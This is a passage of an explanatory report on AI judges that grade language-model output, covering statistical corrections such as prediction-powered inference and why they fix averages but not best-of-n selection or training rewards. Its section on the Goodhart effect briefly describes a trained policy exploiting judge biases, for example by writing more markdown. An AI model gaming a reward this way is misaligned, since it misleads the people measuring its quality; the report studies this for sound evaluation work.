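# Correcting an AI judge's average versus trusting its individual scores for selection and training

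## Judge scores, human labels and the two kinds of use

An AI judge is a large language model that grades text from language models. Its prompt contains a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and it replies with a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common formats. In pointwise grading, the judge gives one answer an absolute score, for instance from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, it chooses the better of two answers, and in reference-guided grading, it grades an answer against a known good one. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adds rankings, multiple-choice selections and written critiques. AI judges are attractive because they are cheap. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, collected 50,000 judge responses for their main sample, and the judging cost about $157.

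We can measure an AI judge's mistakes by comparing its scores with human labels. The judge score, S, can be a point on a scale or a pass/fail verdict coded as 1 or 0. The human label, Y, is the rating that a trusted person gives the same output on the same scale. The judge error is e = S − Y, so a positive e means that the judge scored the output too high.

Treating the human label Y as the target is a convention, and Y is sometimes less reliable than that implies. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) audited 33 judge configurations against workers' ratings of AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. Only one worker rated each answer, so when a judge and a worker disagree, the data can't show which of them is wrong. The estimate of the judge's mean error is less affected. If the workers' errors are independent and average zero, they cancel out over many answers.

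### Sets of outputs and single outputs

Some uses of a judge average its scores over a set of outputs, for example to estimate what share of a chatbot's replies are acceptable or whether this month's version beats last month's. Nobody needs the individual scores once the average has been computed. Other uses rely on individual scores to decide which of four answers to show a user, whether to keep a document in the training set, or whether to reward the model for a reply. Errors in individual scores matter more in these uses because there is no later step where they could cancel out.

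A judge can be poor on single items and still useful in the aggregate. Han and Kim had five judge models re-grade 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. On single battles the judges agreed with the voters only a little: the median Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.22. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, each reached the voters' conclusion about which system was better on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems where the voters had a clear preference. Most of the disagreement washed out. It did not for GPT-6 Luna, which reached a clear conclusion on 14 of those pairs and matched the voters on seven. (Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may be part of the explanation.)

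In research on search engines, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes the same distinction between agreement on individual relevance labels and agreement on the ranking of systems. It adds that agreement on the ranking is easy to reach when the systems differ a lot in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) says a correlation over all prompts can be an adequate check for benchmarking models, but picking among answers to one prompt depends on how the judge orders those answers.

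Filtering does not fit neatly into either kind of use. A rule such as "keep everything above 7" selects individual outputs, but it depends on how high the scores are as well as their order, whereas "keep the top tenth" depends only on their order.

### Three answers to one prompt

Take one prompt and three answers. Human graders rate them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the judge gives them 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0.

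| Answer | Human label (Y) | Judge score (S) | Judge error (e) | Score minus 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | +0.7 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.6 |

The judge overrates the answers by 0.2 on average. Subtracting this mean error from the average judge score gives the corrected mean, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is exactly the human average. The two must be equal because each judge score S is the human label Y plus an error e, so the mean of S is the mean of Y plus the mean of e.

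If we use the corrected scores to pick an answer, C still comes first, at 0.8, although it is the worst of the three. Its quality is 0.3, compared with an expected 0.6 from picking at random. The correction doesn't help because subtracting the same number from every score changes neither their order nor the gaps between them.

A filter does no better. Suppose the rule is to keep answers that score at least 0.7. The human labels would keep A alone, and the raw judge scores keep A and C. The corrected scores keep C alone, so the pass rate is now right, at one in three, and the answer that passes is the wrong one. (Even the right pass rate is a coincidence of these numbers: correcting a mean does not in general correct a share above a cut-off.)

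Two of the three individual scores are now further from their labels. A was off by 0.1 and is now off by 0.3, and B was exact and is now off by 0.2. Only C improved, from an error of 0.7 to 0.5. The average distance from the labels rose from 0.27 to 0.33, but the mean squared error fell from 0.17 to 0.13 because squaring gives more weight to C's large error.

When human labels cover only a small random sample of answers, prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the judge's mean error on that sample to correct its average over a much larger set that only the judge has scored. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies PPI to search metrics, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a related correction for pass/fail verdicts. The guarantees of such methods concern "population parameters" (*Metric Match*,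 2026), such as the mean over all outputs, and do not extend to individual outputs.

A correct average is also poor evidence that the judge contributes anything. In the table, a "judge" that gave every answer 0.6 without reading it would get the mean right. Lyu and Thompson ran essentially this comparison. After they calibrated the judges' acceptance probabilities on worker labels, the error in the estimated overall share of acceptable answers fell to at most 0.1 percentage points. A constant fitted to the labels, with no judge, did about as well. The best of the calibrated judges explained 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings.

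### Random error, constant offset and error that follows a feature

Random error makes scores too high on some answers and too low on others, with no pattern and an average of zero. Part of it arises because language models sample their words, so the same input can produce a different verdict on another run. Han and Kim put 500 of their battles through each judge three times. Flash-Lite returned the same verdict all three times on 100% of them, and Luna did so on 81%. Averaging over a large set of outputs removes random error from the mean, whatever its source. Averaging repeated verdicts on one output removes only the part that changes from run to run. That part can be small, since Flash-Lite's verdicts never changed across runs and still disagreed with many voters. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions setting the judge's sampling temperature to 0 as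 a common trick for steadier ratings. This hides the run-to-run spread but doesn't necessarily make the remaining verdict more accurate. Subtracting a constant doesn't reduce random error, because the error already averages zero.

A constant offset is an error of the same size on every output. Lyu and Thompson illustrate it with five AI-drafted summaries of legal cases, scored from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher is good enough to use. A paralegal gives the summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The judge ranks them in the same order but scores each one four points lower, so the paralegal accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. This is the reverse of the case in the table above. The judge still works for someone who only wants to pick the best summary. Collecting more judge scores would not correct the acceptance rate, because averaging does not remove an error that every score shares, but adding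 four points to each score corrects it completely.

Real judges often have an offset, though never such a clean one. In the audit, the mean error differed from zero for all 33 configurations, and 29 of them scored below the workers. The median configuration scored 1.18 points too low, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3.23 points too low. Whoever sets up the judge can also accidentally shift its scores upward. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) held the answers fixed and varied only the mix of "yes" and "no" among the worked examples in the judge's prompt. A tilt towards "yes" inflated measured accuracy on the question-answering benchmark NExT-QA by 26.8 points, while an equal tilt towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but left the judge unreliable on individual items. More complex rescaling has the same limit. Across the calibration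 methods in *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

The errors that matter most for selection depend on features of the answer, such as its length, its formatting or its similarity to the judge's own writing. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested formatting with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and one in plain prose. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for prose from the share for markdown. The difference was between +0.40 and +0.76 for four of the five judges and +0.10 for the fifth, GPT-4o. To test length, Soumik compared ordinary answers with versions about 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer ones (+0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones (−0.12).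 Since even the direction of the length bias depends on the judge, no single correction can be applied to all judges.

Those judges date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have leanings too. Han and Kim measured how far each judge's scores exceeded human votes, and compared the excess for its own provider's systems with the excess for other providers' systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the excess for its own provider's systems was 0.17 higher for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.19 higher for Flash-Lite. It was 0.14 lower for Haiku, so resembling the judge's own family can also count against an answer. Claude Opus 4, an older model, ranked seventh of nine systems in human votes but fourth in the Opus 5.5 judge's scores. Arena votes record taste rather than correctness, so some of that gap may reflect quality that casual voters overlook.

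The effect of a constant correction on such errors depends on whether the feature varies between systems or within one. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the score of every answer in markdown. System P always writes markdown, system Q never does, and humans rate both at 0.6 on average, so the judge's averages are 0.8 and 0.6. Subtracting the mean error over both systems, 0.1, gives 0.7 and 0.5, which leaves P's false lead unchanged. Correcting each system separately gives 0.6 for both, but requires human labels for each. If a single system writes markdown in half its answers, subtracting one number from all its scores cannot help with selection, because the markdown answers still have a 0.2 advantage over the plain ones.

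The difficulty of the prompt has a different effect, because all answers to a prompt share it. If the judge is too lenient on hard questions by the same amount for every answer, the error distorts comparisons between prompts but doesn't affect the choice between answers to the same prompt. What the judge gets right about difficulty doesn't affect that choice either. Landesberg points out that a judge and a reference that both score easy prompts high will correlate well overall, but that this agreement doesn't help distinguish the answers to any one prompt.

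Adding judges averages out their errors only if those errors are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, argue that models with overlapping training data and similar feedback training can agree for the same wrong reason, so a panel's majority vote does not make the verdict on an individual item reliable. *CARE* (2026) explicitly models shared causes of error, such as verbosity and formality. Han and Kim found that three low-cost judges from different providers all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. That figure overstates how much error the judges share, because all three could also disagree with a voter who made an eccentric choice. Extra verdicts from the same judge have a similar limit. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair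 of systems, Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce the voters' preference reliably on 8 of 23 pairs.

### Selection and training by score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use individual scores, and it doesn't change the model. The model writes n answers to one prompt, the judge scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is usually called the policy, and it is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. The policy generates some answers, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. In the classic recipe that Lambert describes, the scorer is a reward model trained on human preferences, but an AI judge can take its place.

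KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For a new policy P and a starting policy Q, it is the sum, over all answers y, of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)). If the starting policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.37 in natural-log units. If nothing has changed, it is zero. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of it from the reward to penalize movement away from the starting policy. Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, because keeping only the top-scored answer shifts the distribution of answers users see, even though no weights change.

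The Goodhart effect is the growing gap between a measure and its target when people choose or train outputs to raise the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. In S = Y + e, choosing or training for a higher judge score S can raise the judge's error e as well as the target Y, because the procedure can't distinguish an answer that scores high because it is good from one that the judge overrates. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, since the policy learns to earn higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score doesn't exactly match the goal. The policy can't exploit a constant offset, because every answer receives it, but it can exploit a bonus for markdown by writing more markdown. The mean judge error then rises, so a correction measured on the starting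 policy's answers no longer fits the trained policy's answers.

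## Estimating an average with a few human labels

If the set of outputs is fixed and we only want its average quality, a few hundred human labels can remove an AI judge's bias, however large. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does this in four steps.

1. Draw a random sample of n outputs and have people label them.
2. Score those n outputs with the judge, along with N others that nobody has labelled. N is usually much larger than n, and the judge's prompt and settings must stay the same throughout.
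3. Compute the mean judge error on the labelled sample. This is the correction. Subtract it from the judge's average over the N unlabelled outputs to get the corrected mean.
4. Compute the 95% confidence interval, which is the corrected mean plus or minus 1.96 × √(Var(S)/N + Var(e)/n).

Here Var(S) is the variance of the judge scores and Var(e) is the variance of the judge errors. We estimate both from the data.

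### Why a bad judge doesn't bias the estimate

Write E[S] for the judge's average over all the outputs we could have drawn, and E[Y] for the human average over the same outputs. The judge's average over the N unlabelled outputs has an expected value of E[S]. The labelled outputs are a random draw from the same source, so the mean error on them has an expected value of E[S] − E[Y]. Subtracting gives

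E[S] − (E[S] − E[Y]) = E[Y].

This derivation holds however inaccurate the judge is, even if it flips a coin or gets every verdict backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states the result for pass/fail verdicts and shows that it holds at every sample size. "Unbiased" means right on average over many repetitions of the sampling, so any single corrected mean can still be too high or too low, and the interval estimates by how much.

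The variance is also easy to derive. The corrected mean is one average minus another, and the two averages come from separate sets of outputs, so their variances add. An average of N scores has variance Var(S)/N and an average of n errors has variance Var(e)/n, which gives

Var(corrected mean) = Var(S)/N + Var(e)/n.

Judge scores are cheap, so we can make Var(S)/N as small as we like. Var(e)/n shrinks only if we collect more human labels or find a judge whose errors vary less. The average error doesn't affect this term. If a judge scores every output exactly four points too low, as in the earlier example of the paralegal's summaries, Var(e) is zero and a single human label is enough to correct the judge's average.

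### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 10,400 chatbot replies and wants to know what share of them is acceptable. It sends a random 400 to human graders and runs the judge on all 10,400. The judge passes 80% of the 10,000 unlabelled replies. On the 400 labelled replies, the verdicts are as follows.

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 68% (272) | 12% (48) | 80% |
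| Judge fails | 4% (16) | 16% (64) | 20% |
| Total | 72% | 28% | 100% |

The judge's error is +1 on the 48 replies that only the judge passes, −1 on the 16 that only the human passes, and 0 on the rest. The mean error is (48 − 16)/400 = 0.08, so the corrected mean is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72.

Var(S) is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The squared error is 1 on 16% of the replies, so Var(e) is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.1536. The variance of the corrected mean is then 0.16/10,000 + 0.1536/400 = 0.0004, and the second term, which comes from the human labels, accounts for 96% of it. The standard error is therefore 0.02, and the 95% margin is about 0.039.

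If the company had reported the judge's average without correcting it, it would have published 0.80 with a margin of 0.008. That interval is five times narrower than the corrected one and far from 0.72. With only the 400 human labels, it would have reported 0.72 with a margin of 0.044. Adding the 10,000 judge scores reduced the margin to 0.039, a real gain but perhaps smaller than one would hope for from a judge that agrees with humans 84% of the time.

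### Giving the judge less weight

Plain PPI can be less precise than ignoring the judge's scores. If a coin flip replaced the judge in the example, the estimate would still be unbiased, but Var(e) would rise to about 0.45 and the margin to 0.067, compared with 0.044 from the human labels alone. The coin flips carry no information, so subtracting them just adds noise.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight, λ:

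weighted estimate = (mean of Y on the n labelled outputs) + λ × (mean of S on the N unlabelled outputs − mean of S on the n labelled outputs).

Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the human average alone. Suppose that, by luck, the 400 labelled replies were a little better than the rest. The judge passes 83% of them but only 80% of the others, and humans pass 74% of the labelled replies. The judge's scores are then evidence that the human average is slightly too high. Plain PPI lowers it by the full 3 points, to 71%, while λ = 0.625 lowers it by 1.9 points, to about 72%.

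The difference in brackets has an expected value of zero, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. We can therefore choose λ to minimize the variance, which is

Var(Y)/n + λ² × Var(S) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × Cov(Y, S)/n.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = Cov(Y, S) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(S)).

In the worked example, the covariance is 0.68 − 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.104, so λ* = 0.104/(1.04 × 0.16) = 0.625. The judge passes 80% of both sets, so the estimate remains 0.72, but the margin falls to 0.036. For the coin flip, the covariance is zero, so λ* is zero and the method uses only the human labels.

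In one case simulated by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the true outcomes have variance 1 and the predictions equal the outcomes plus independent noise of variance 1. The prediction error varies as much as the outcome, so plain PPI gains nothing over using the human labels alone. The best weight on the predictions is about 0.5, which nearly halves the estimate's variance.

With the best weight λ, PPI++ is guaranteed to be at least as precise as human labels alone, but only asymptotically, as the samples grow large. We have to estimate λ from the same few labels we use for the correction, which loses a little precision in small samples. This is unlikely to matter with 400 labels, but with 30 a cautious statistician might not rely on the guarantee, and the normal approximation behind the 1.96 is also rougher.

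### Correcting by the judge's error rates

An older correction for pass/fail verdicts comes from medical testing, where epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and it needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of human-passed outputs that the judge also passes, here 0.68/0.72 = 0.944. Specificity is the share of human-failed outputs that the judge also fails, here 0.16/0.28 = 0.571. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate should be

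sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is 0.371/0.516 = 0.72, the same answer as before. The margin, using the variance formula that Chen and colleagues give, is 0.064, much wider than PPI's 0.039 and wider even than the 0.044 we get without a judge. One reason is that the method uses the 400 labels only to learn the error rates, and discards the direct evidence that humans passed 72% of them. The other is that it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip. Here J is 0.516, so dividing by it nearly doubles any sampling error in the numerator.

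Chen and colleagues prove that, for any imperfect judge that beats chance, plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. In their simulations with judges of 0.6 sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled and repeated the split 1,000 times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. In some comparisons, intervals from the raw judge verdicts never contained the true win rate.

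PPI++ compares well with the other corrections in these results, but it isn't clear that the judges helped at all. A 10% sample was only 41 to 49 votes, and the usual formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide from that many votes alone. The judges were weak on this task, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their scores gave any correction little information to use.

The error-rate method has one advantage over PPI. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, we can measure them once and reuse them on a set of outputs with a different pass rate. We can't reuse PPI's mean error this way, because it depends on the proportion of good and bad outputs. However, the evidence on whether error rates are stable across systems is discouraging (see the comparison of two systems below).

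### Calibrating the scores first

Calibration is another way to get the same average. It uses the labelled sample to estimate the average human label for each judge score, then replaces the score with that estimate. In the example, humans pass 0.68/0.80 = 85% of the replies that the judge passes and 0.04/0.20 = 20% of those it fails, so we count each judge pass as 0.85 and each judge fail as 0.20. The average over the 10,000 replies is then 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.72. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses calibrated judge scores to estimate a policy's average quality.

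Chen and colleagues show that calibration and PPI++ are equivalent for binary scores, such as pass/fail verdicts. In this example, the gap between the two calibrated values is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65, and dividing it by 1 + n/N gives 0.625, the best weight found earlier.

The methods differ when the judge rates on a scale. PPI++ multiplies every score by the same λ, so it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. A flexible calibration can give each step its own value. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues had a judge give ratings of 1, 2 or 3. The true mean quality was 1 for items rated 1 and 2 for items rated 2, and they raised it from 3 to as much as 9 for items rated 3. PPI and PPI++ still produced valid intervals, but the calibrated versions produced narrower ones. Like PPI, their estimator also adds the average leftover error on the labelled sample, because a calibration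 curve with the wrong shape would otherwise bias the average.

As with a constant correction, none of this tells us which of the passed replies are bad, which matters when the judge filters outputs.

### How many labels a judge can save

The last column below gives the number of human labels that would produce each margin in the example without a judge.

| Method, using the same 400 labels | 95% margin | Equivalent human labels |
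|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.044 | 400 |
| PPI | 0.039 | 504 |
| PPI++ | 0.036 | 590 |
| Error-rate correction | 0.064 | 190 |

More judge scores would hardly raise the effective number of human labels above 590. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that a judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between judge scores and human labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.335, so the limit is about 1.5, or 602 labels, even with infinitely many judge scores. For 400 labels to give as precise an estimate as 4,000, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

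Their main theorem bounds this correlation. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets a passing label, then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at best double the value of the labels. They read this as a limit on evaluating new frontier models, which may well be better at the task than the judge.

Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts agree with the human labels 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge fails every wrong answer (10% of answers) and also fails another 10% that are right, so only half of the answers it fails are really wrong. This gives ρ² = 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. If the judge's mistakes are instead to pass every wrong answer, it passes everything and its scores contain no information, although it still agrees with humans 90% of the time.

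The theorem has several conditions:

- Both the human labels and the judge scores are pass/fail. For continuous judge scores, the authors prove a somewhat weaker version.
- The estimator is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box, so it doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the prompt.
- The judge's agreement rate is no higher than the model's pass rate. This is natural when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. It can fail when judging is much easier, for example because the judge has an answer key.

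The worked example doesn't meet the last condition, since the judge agrees with humans on 84% of replies and only 72% of replies pass. The limit of two therefore doesn't apply, but the gain is still only 1.5. Similarly, Dorner and colleagues found that savings of more than a factor of two were rare on the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MT-Bench (open-ended conversation), and occurred only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Those judges are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age because it compares the judge with the model it evaluates, and both have improved.

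Other published savings are similar in size. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* combined 30 human-labelled search queries with 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. This reduced the standard error for the share of relevant results in the top four from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, about the precision that 48 human-labelled queries would give alone. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, the equivalent was about 40 queries, and judging cost $79 instead of $946. Using 3,000 judged queries instead of 60,000 gave nearly the same standard error, so most of the $946 added little precision.

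One way around the theorem is to accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that the labelled sample makes plausible. This rules out implausible error rates when labels are scarce, but it biases the estimate if the range is wrong. The mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. In the best case, a version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group lowered it by about 30% relative to the strongest alternative, roughly the same reduction as 40% more labels would give.

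### What the guarantee assumes

PPI makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but it does assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs we want to know about. Choosing outputs to label because they look suspicious can severely bias the estimate. Suppose the company in the example had drawn its 400 labels only from replies that the judge failed. Humans pass 20% of those, so the mean error would be −0.20 and the corrected pass rate would be 0.80 + 0.20 = 100%. If it had labelled only replies that the judge passed, the mean error would be +0.15 and the estimate 65%. We can label some kinds of output more heavily if we know each output's chance of selection and weight its label by the inverse of that chance.

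Both samples must also come from the same distribution. Labels from March don't correct the judge's average for June if the chatbot or its users have changed. The formula will still return a narrow interval, with no sign of a problem. The same problem arises when training changes the policy.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists this comparability as one of three core assumptions. Another is that the predictor is independent of the data used for the inference, so we shouldn't tune an AI judge's prompt on the same 400 labels we later use for the correction. Tuning makes the judge's errors smaller on those outputs than elsewhere, so the correction is too small. The third is that the predictor's inputs are available for every item. A judge that returns no usable verdict on some outputs causes a similar problem, unless those outputs are like the rest.

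The interval doesn't include mistakes by the human graders either. If they are too lenient, PPI will faithfully reproduce their leniency.

### Comparing two systems

Often we only want to know which of two systems has the higher pass rate. If the judge had the same mean error on both, the error would cancel and we wouldn't need a correction. A high agreement rate doesn't ensure that the errors are equal. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge with 90% agreement can overrate one system by up to 10 points and underrate the other by up to 10, so it is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 20 points.

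The errors can even favour the worse system. When a judge uses its own answers as the key, a better model loses points wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to MMLU as the key to grade Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it with some mistakes corrected. Although GPT-4's answers were 84% accurate, grading against them put the models in reverse order of accuracy.

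The safe approach is to label a random sample from each system and correct each one separately. With the numbers from the worked example and 400 labels per system, plain PPI gives the difference a margin of 0.055, so a gap of five points would remain unresolved. Pairing helps. If both systems answer the same prompts and graders label both answers, we can apply PPI directly to the difference between the two scores on each prompt. The variance then depends on

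Var(e_A − e_B) = Var(e_A) + Var(e_B) − 2 × Cov(e_A, e_B).

The judge is often lenient toward both answers on a hard prompt, and that shared leniency then cancels out. If the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and their judge scores do too, the margin falls from 0.055 to 0.039 with the same number of labels.

Measuring the judge's error rates on one system and reusing them for the other halves the labelling cost, but it can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose systems A and B both have a true pass rate of 72%, but the judge wrongly passes 53% of B's bad replies and 43% of A's. The judge's pass rate for B is then about 0.828, which gives B a false lead of 2.8 points. Correcting B with A's error rates gives an estimate of 0.774 and widens the false lead to 5.4 points, because the method divides the discrepancy by J.

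*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this failure in real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 behind with the other. Reusing one system's error rates for both widened the false deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. J was much lower for Gemma 3 (0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen (0.38 and 0.53), which was a warning sign. On the mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the reused rates still produced a statistically clear lead for Qwen when the systems were practically tied. So finding no clear difference in J isn't enough to justify sharing labels,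 and checking for one requires labels from both systems anyway.

PPI++ with separate labels did best in Fiedler's comparisons. On mathematics, its estimates were within a point or so of the truth. On biology, it put the right system ahead but overstated the lead, estimating it at 14.9 and 13.7 points. Of its four biology intervals, two of which used twice as many labels, three missed the true value. This looks odd for a method that is supposed to be unbiased, but a plausible explanation is that the judges were so poor on Gemma 3's answers that PPI++ gave them little weight and relied mostly on the human labels. If the labelled questions happened to favour Gemma 3, the estimates with both judges would be too high for the same reason. Human labels on a fresh random sample would test this explanation, while more verdicts from either judge would add very little.

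## Testing whether a judge can rank answers to the same prompt

In the earlier example with three answers, subtracting the judge's mean error left the worst answer in first place. Subtracting a constant from every score can never change which answer comes first. Let S₁, ..., Sₙ be the judge's scores for n answers to the same prompt, and suppose answer 1 has the highest, so S₁ > Sⱼ for every other answer j. Subtracting any number c from both sides gives S₁ − c > Sⱼ − c, so answer 1 stays first no matter how many human labels were used to estimate c.

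Applying a strictly increasing function f to a judge's scores doesn't change how they rank answers to the same prompt. If S₁ > Sⱼ, then f(S₁) > f(Sⱼ), so the top answer stays on top, and answers with equal scores stay tied. Multiplying every score by a positive weight λ, as PPI++ does, is one example. Landesberg proves as a lemma that such recalibrations preserve the ranking, and concludes that the ability to rank has to come from the judge's raw scores.

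Isotonic calibration is a partial exception, because it can create ties between answers, though it never puts the lower-scored answer ahead. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use it to map judge scores S to labels Y. It finds the function f that minimizes the sum of (Y − f(S))² over the labelled outputs, where f can be flat in places but can never decrease. Suppose outputs that the judge scored 7 have an average label of 0.70, and an equal number that it scored 8 have an average of 0.60. The function can't go down between 7 and 8, so the best fit gives both scores 0.65. An answer scored 8 used to beat an answer scored 7, but now they tie and the choice between them is random.

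Estimating a separate offset for each prompt doesn't help with selection either, because all answers to a prompt receive the same offset and the proof above applies again.

### Corrections that can change the order

A correction can reorder the answers to one prompt only if it changes their scores by different amounts. Suppose the judge gives a long answer 0.80 and a short one 0.75, and human labels show that it overrates long answers by 0.10. The corrected scores are 0.70 and 0.75, so the short answer now ranks higher. This fixes a mistake if the estimated bias applies to this pair, but may introduce one if it doesn't.

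One way to get such a correction wrong is to reuse one designed for another judge. For example, a length penalty that suits Llama 3.3-70B would worsen the slight bias towards shorter answers that Soumik found in Claude Sonnet 4.

People may also share part of the judge's preference. Soumik had two annotators compare 30 of the pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Most of the judges' preference therefore looks like bias, but a correction that removed all of it might remove a little that people agree with. (With 30 pairs, 57% is hard to distinguish from 50%.)

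Differences between prompts can also bias the estimate of the length effect. Suppose coding questions get long answers and the judge is lenient on code. If we regress the judge's error on length across all prompts, the leniency will appear as an effect of length. The correction will then wrongly penalize the longer of two answers to the same coding question. Estimating the length effect from differences between answers to the same prompt avoids this.

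### Prompt averages and deviations

People usually check a judge by computing one correlation between its scores and the human labels over all prompts and answers. This correlation is a poor measure of how well the judge ranks answers to the same prompt. Each judge score is the judge's average over all answers to that prompt plus the answer's deviation from that average, and human labels can be split the same way. Selection within a prompt uses only the deviations, but the overall correlation uses both parts.

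Here is an invented example with two prompts and two answers to each.

| Answer | Human label | Judge score | Human deviation | Judge deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, A | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Easy prompt, B | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Hard prompt, C | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hard prompt, D | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The overall correlation is 0.95, high enough to pass almost any audit, yet the judge picks the worse answer both times. The within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation between the two columns of deviations, is −1.

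The deviations average zero within each prompt, so they don't covary with the prompt averages, and the overall correlation r splits into two terms:

r = r_between × √(b_S × b_Y) + r_within × √(w_S × w_Y).

Here r_between is the correlation of the prompt averages, and r_within is the within-prompt correlation. The share of the judge scores' variance that lies between prompts is b_S, and the share within prompts is w_S = 1 − b_S. The corresponding shares for the labels are b_Y and w_Y. If most of the variance lies between prompts, the second term is small whatever r_within is. Landesberg shows that the covariance of pass/fail labels or pairwise preferences splits in the same way, so switching to binary labels doesn't remove the problem. The paper also sketches a proof that a given overall correlation is compatible with any level of recovery between 0 and 100%.

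### A benchmark with 5,000 prompts

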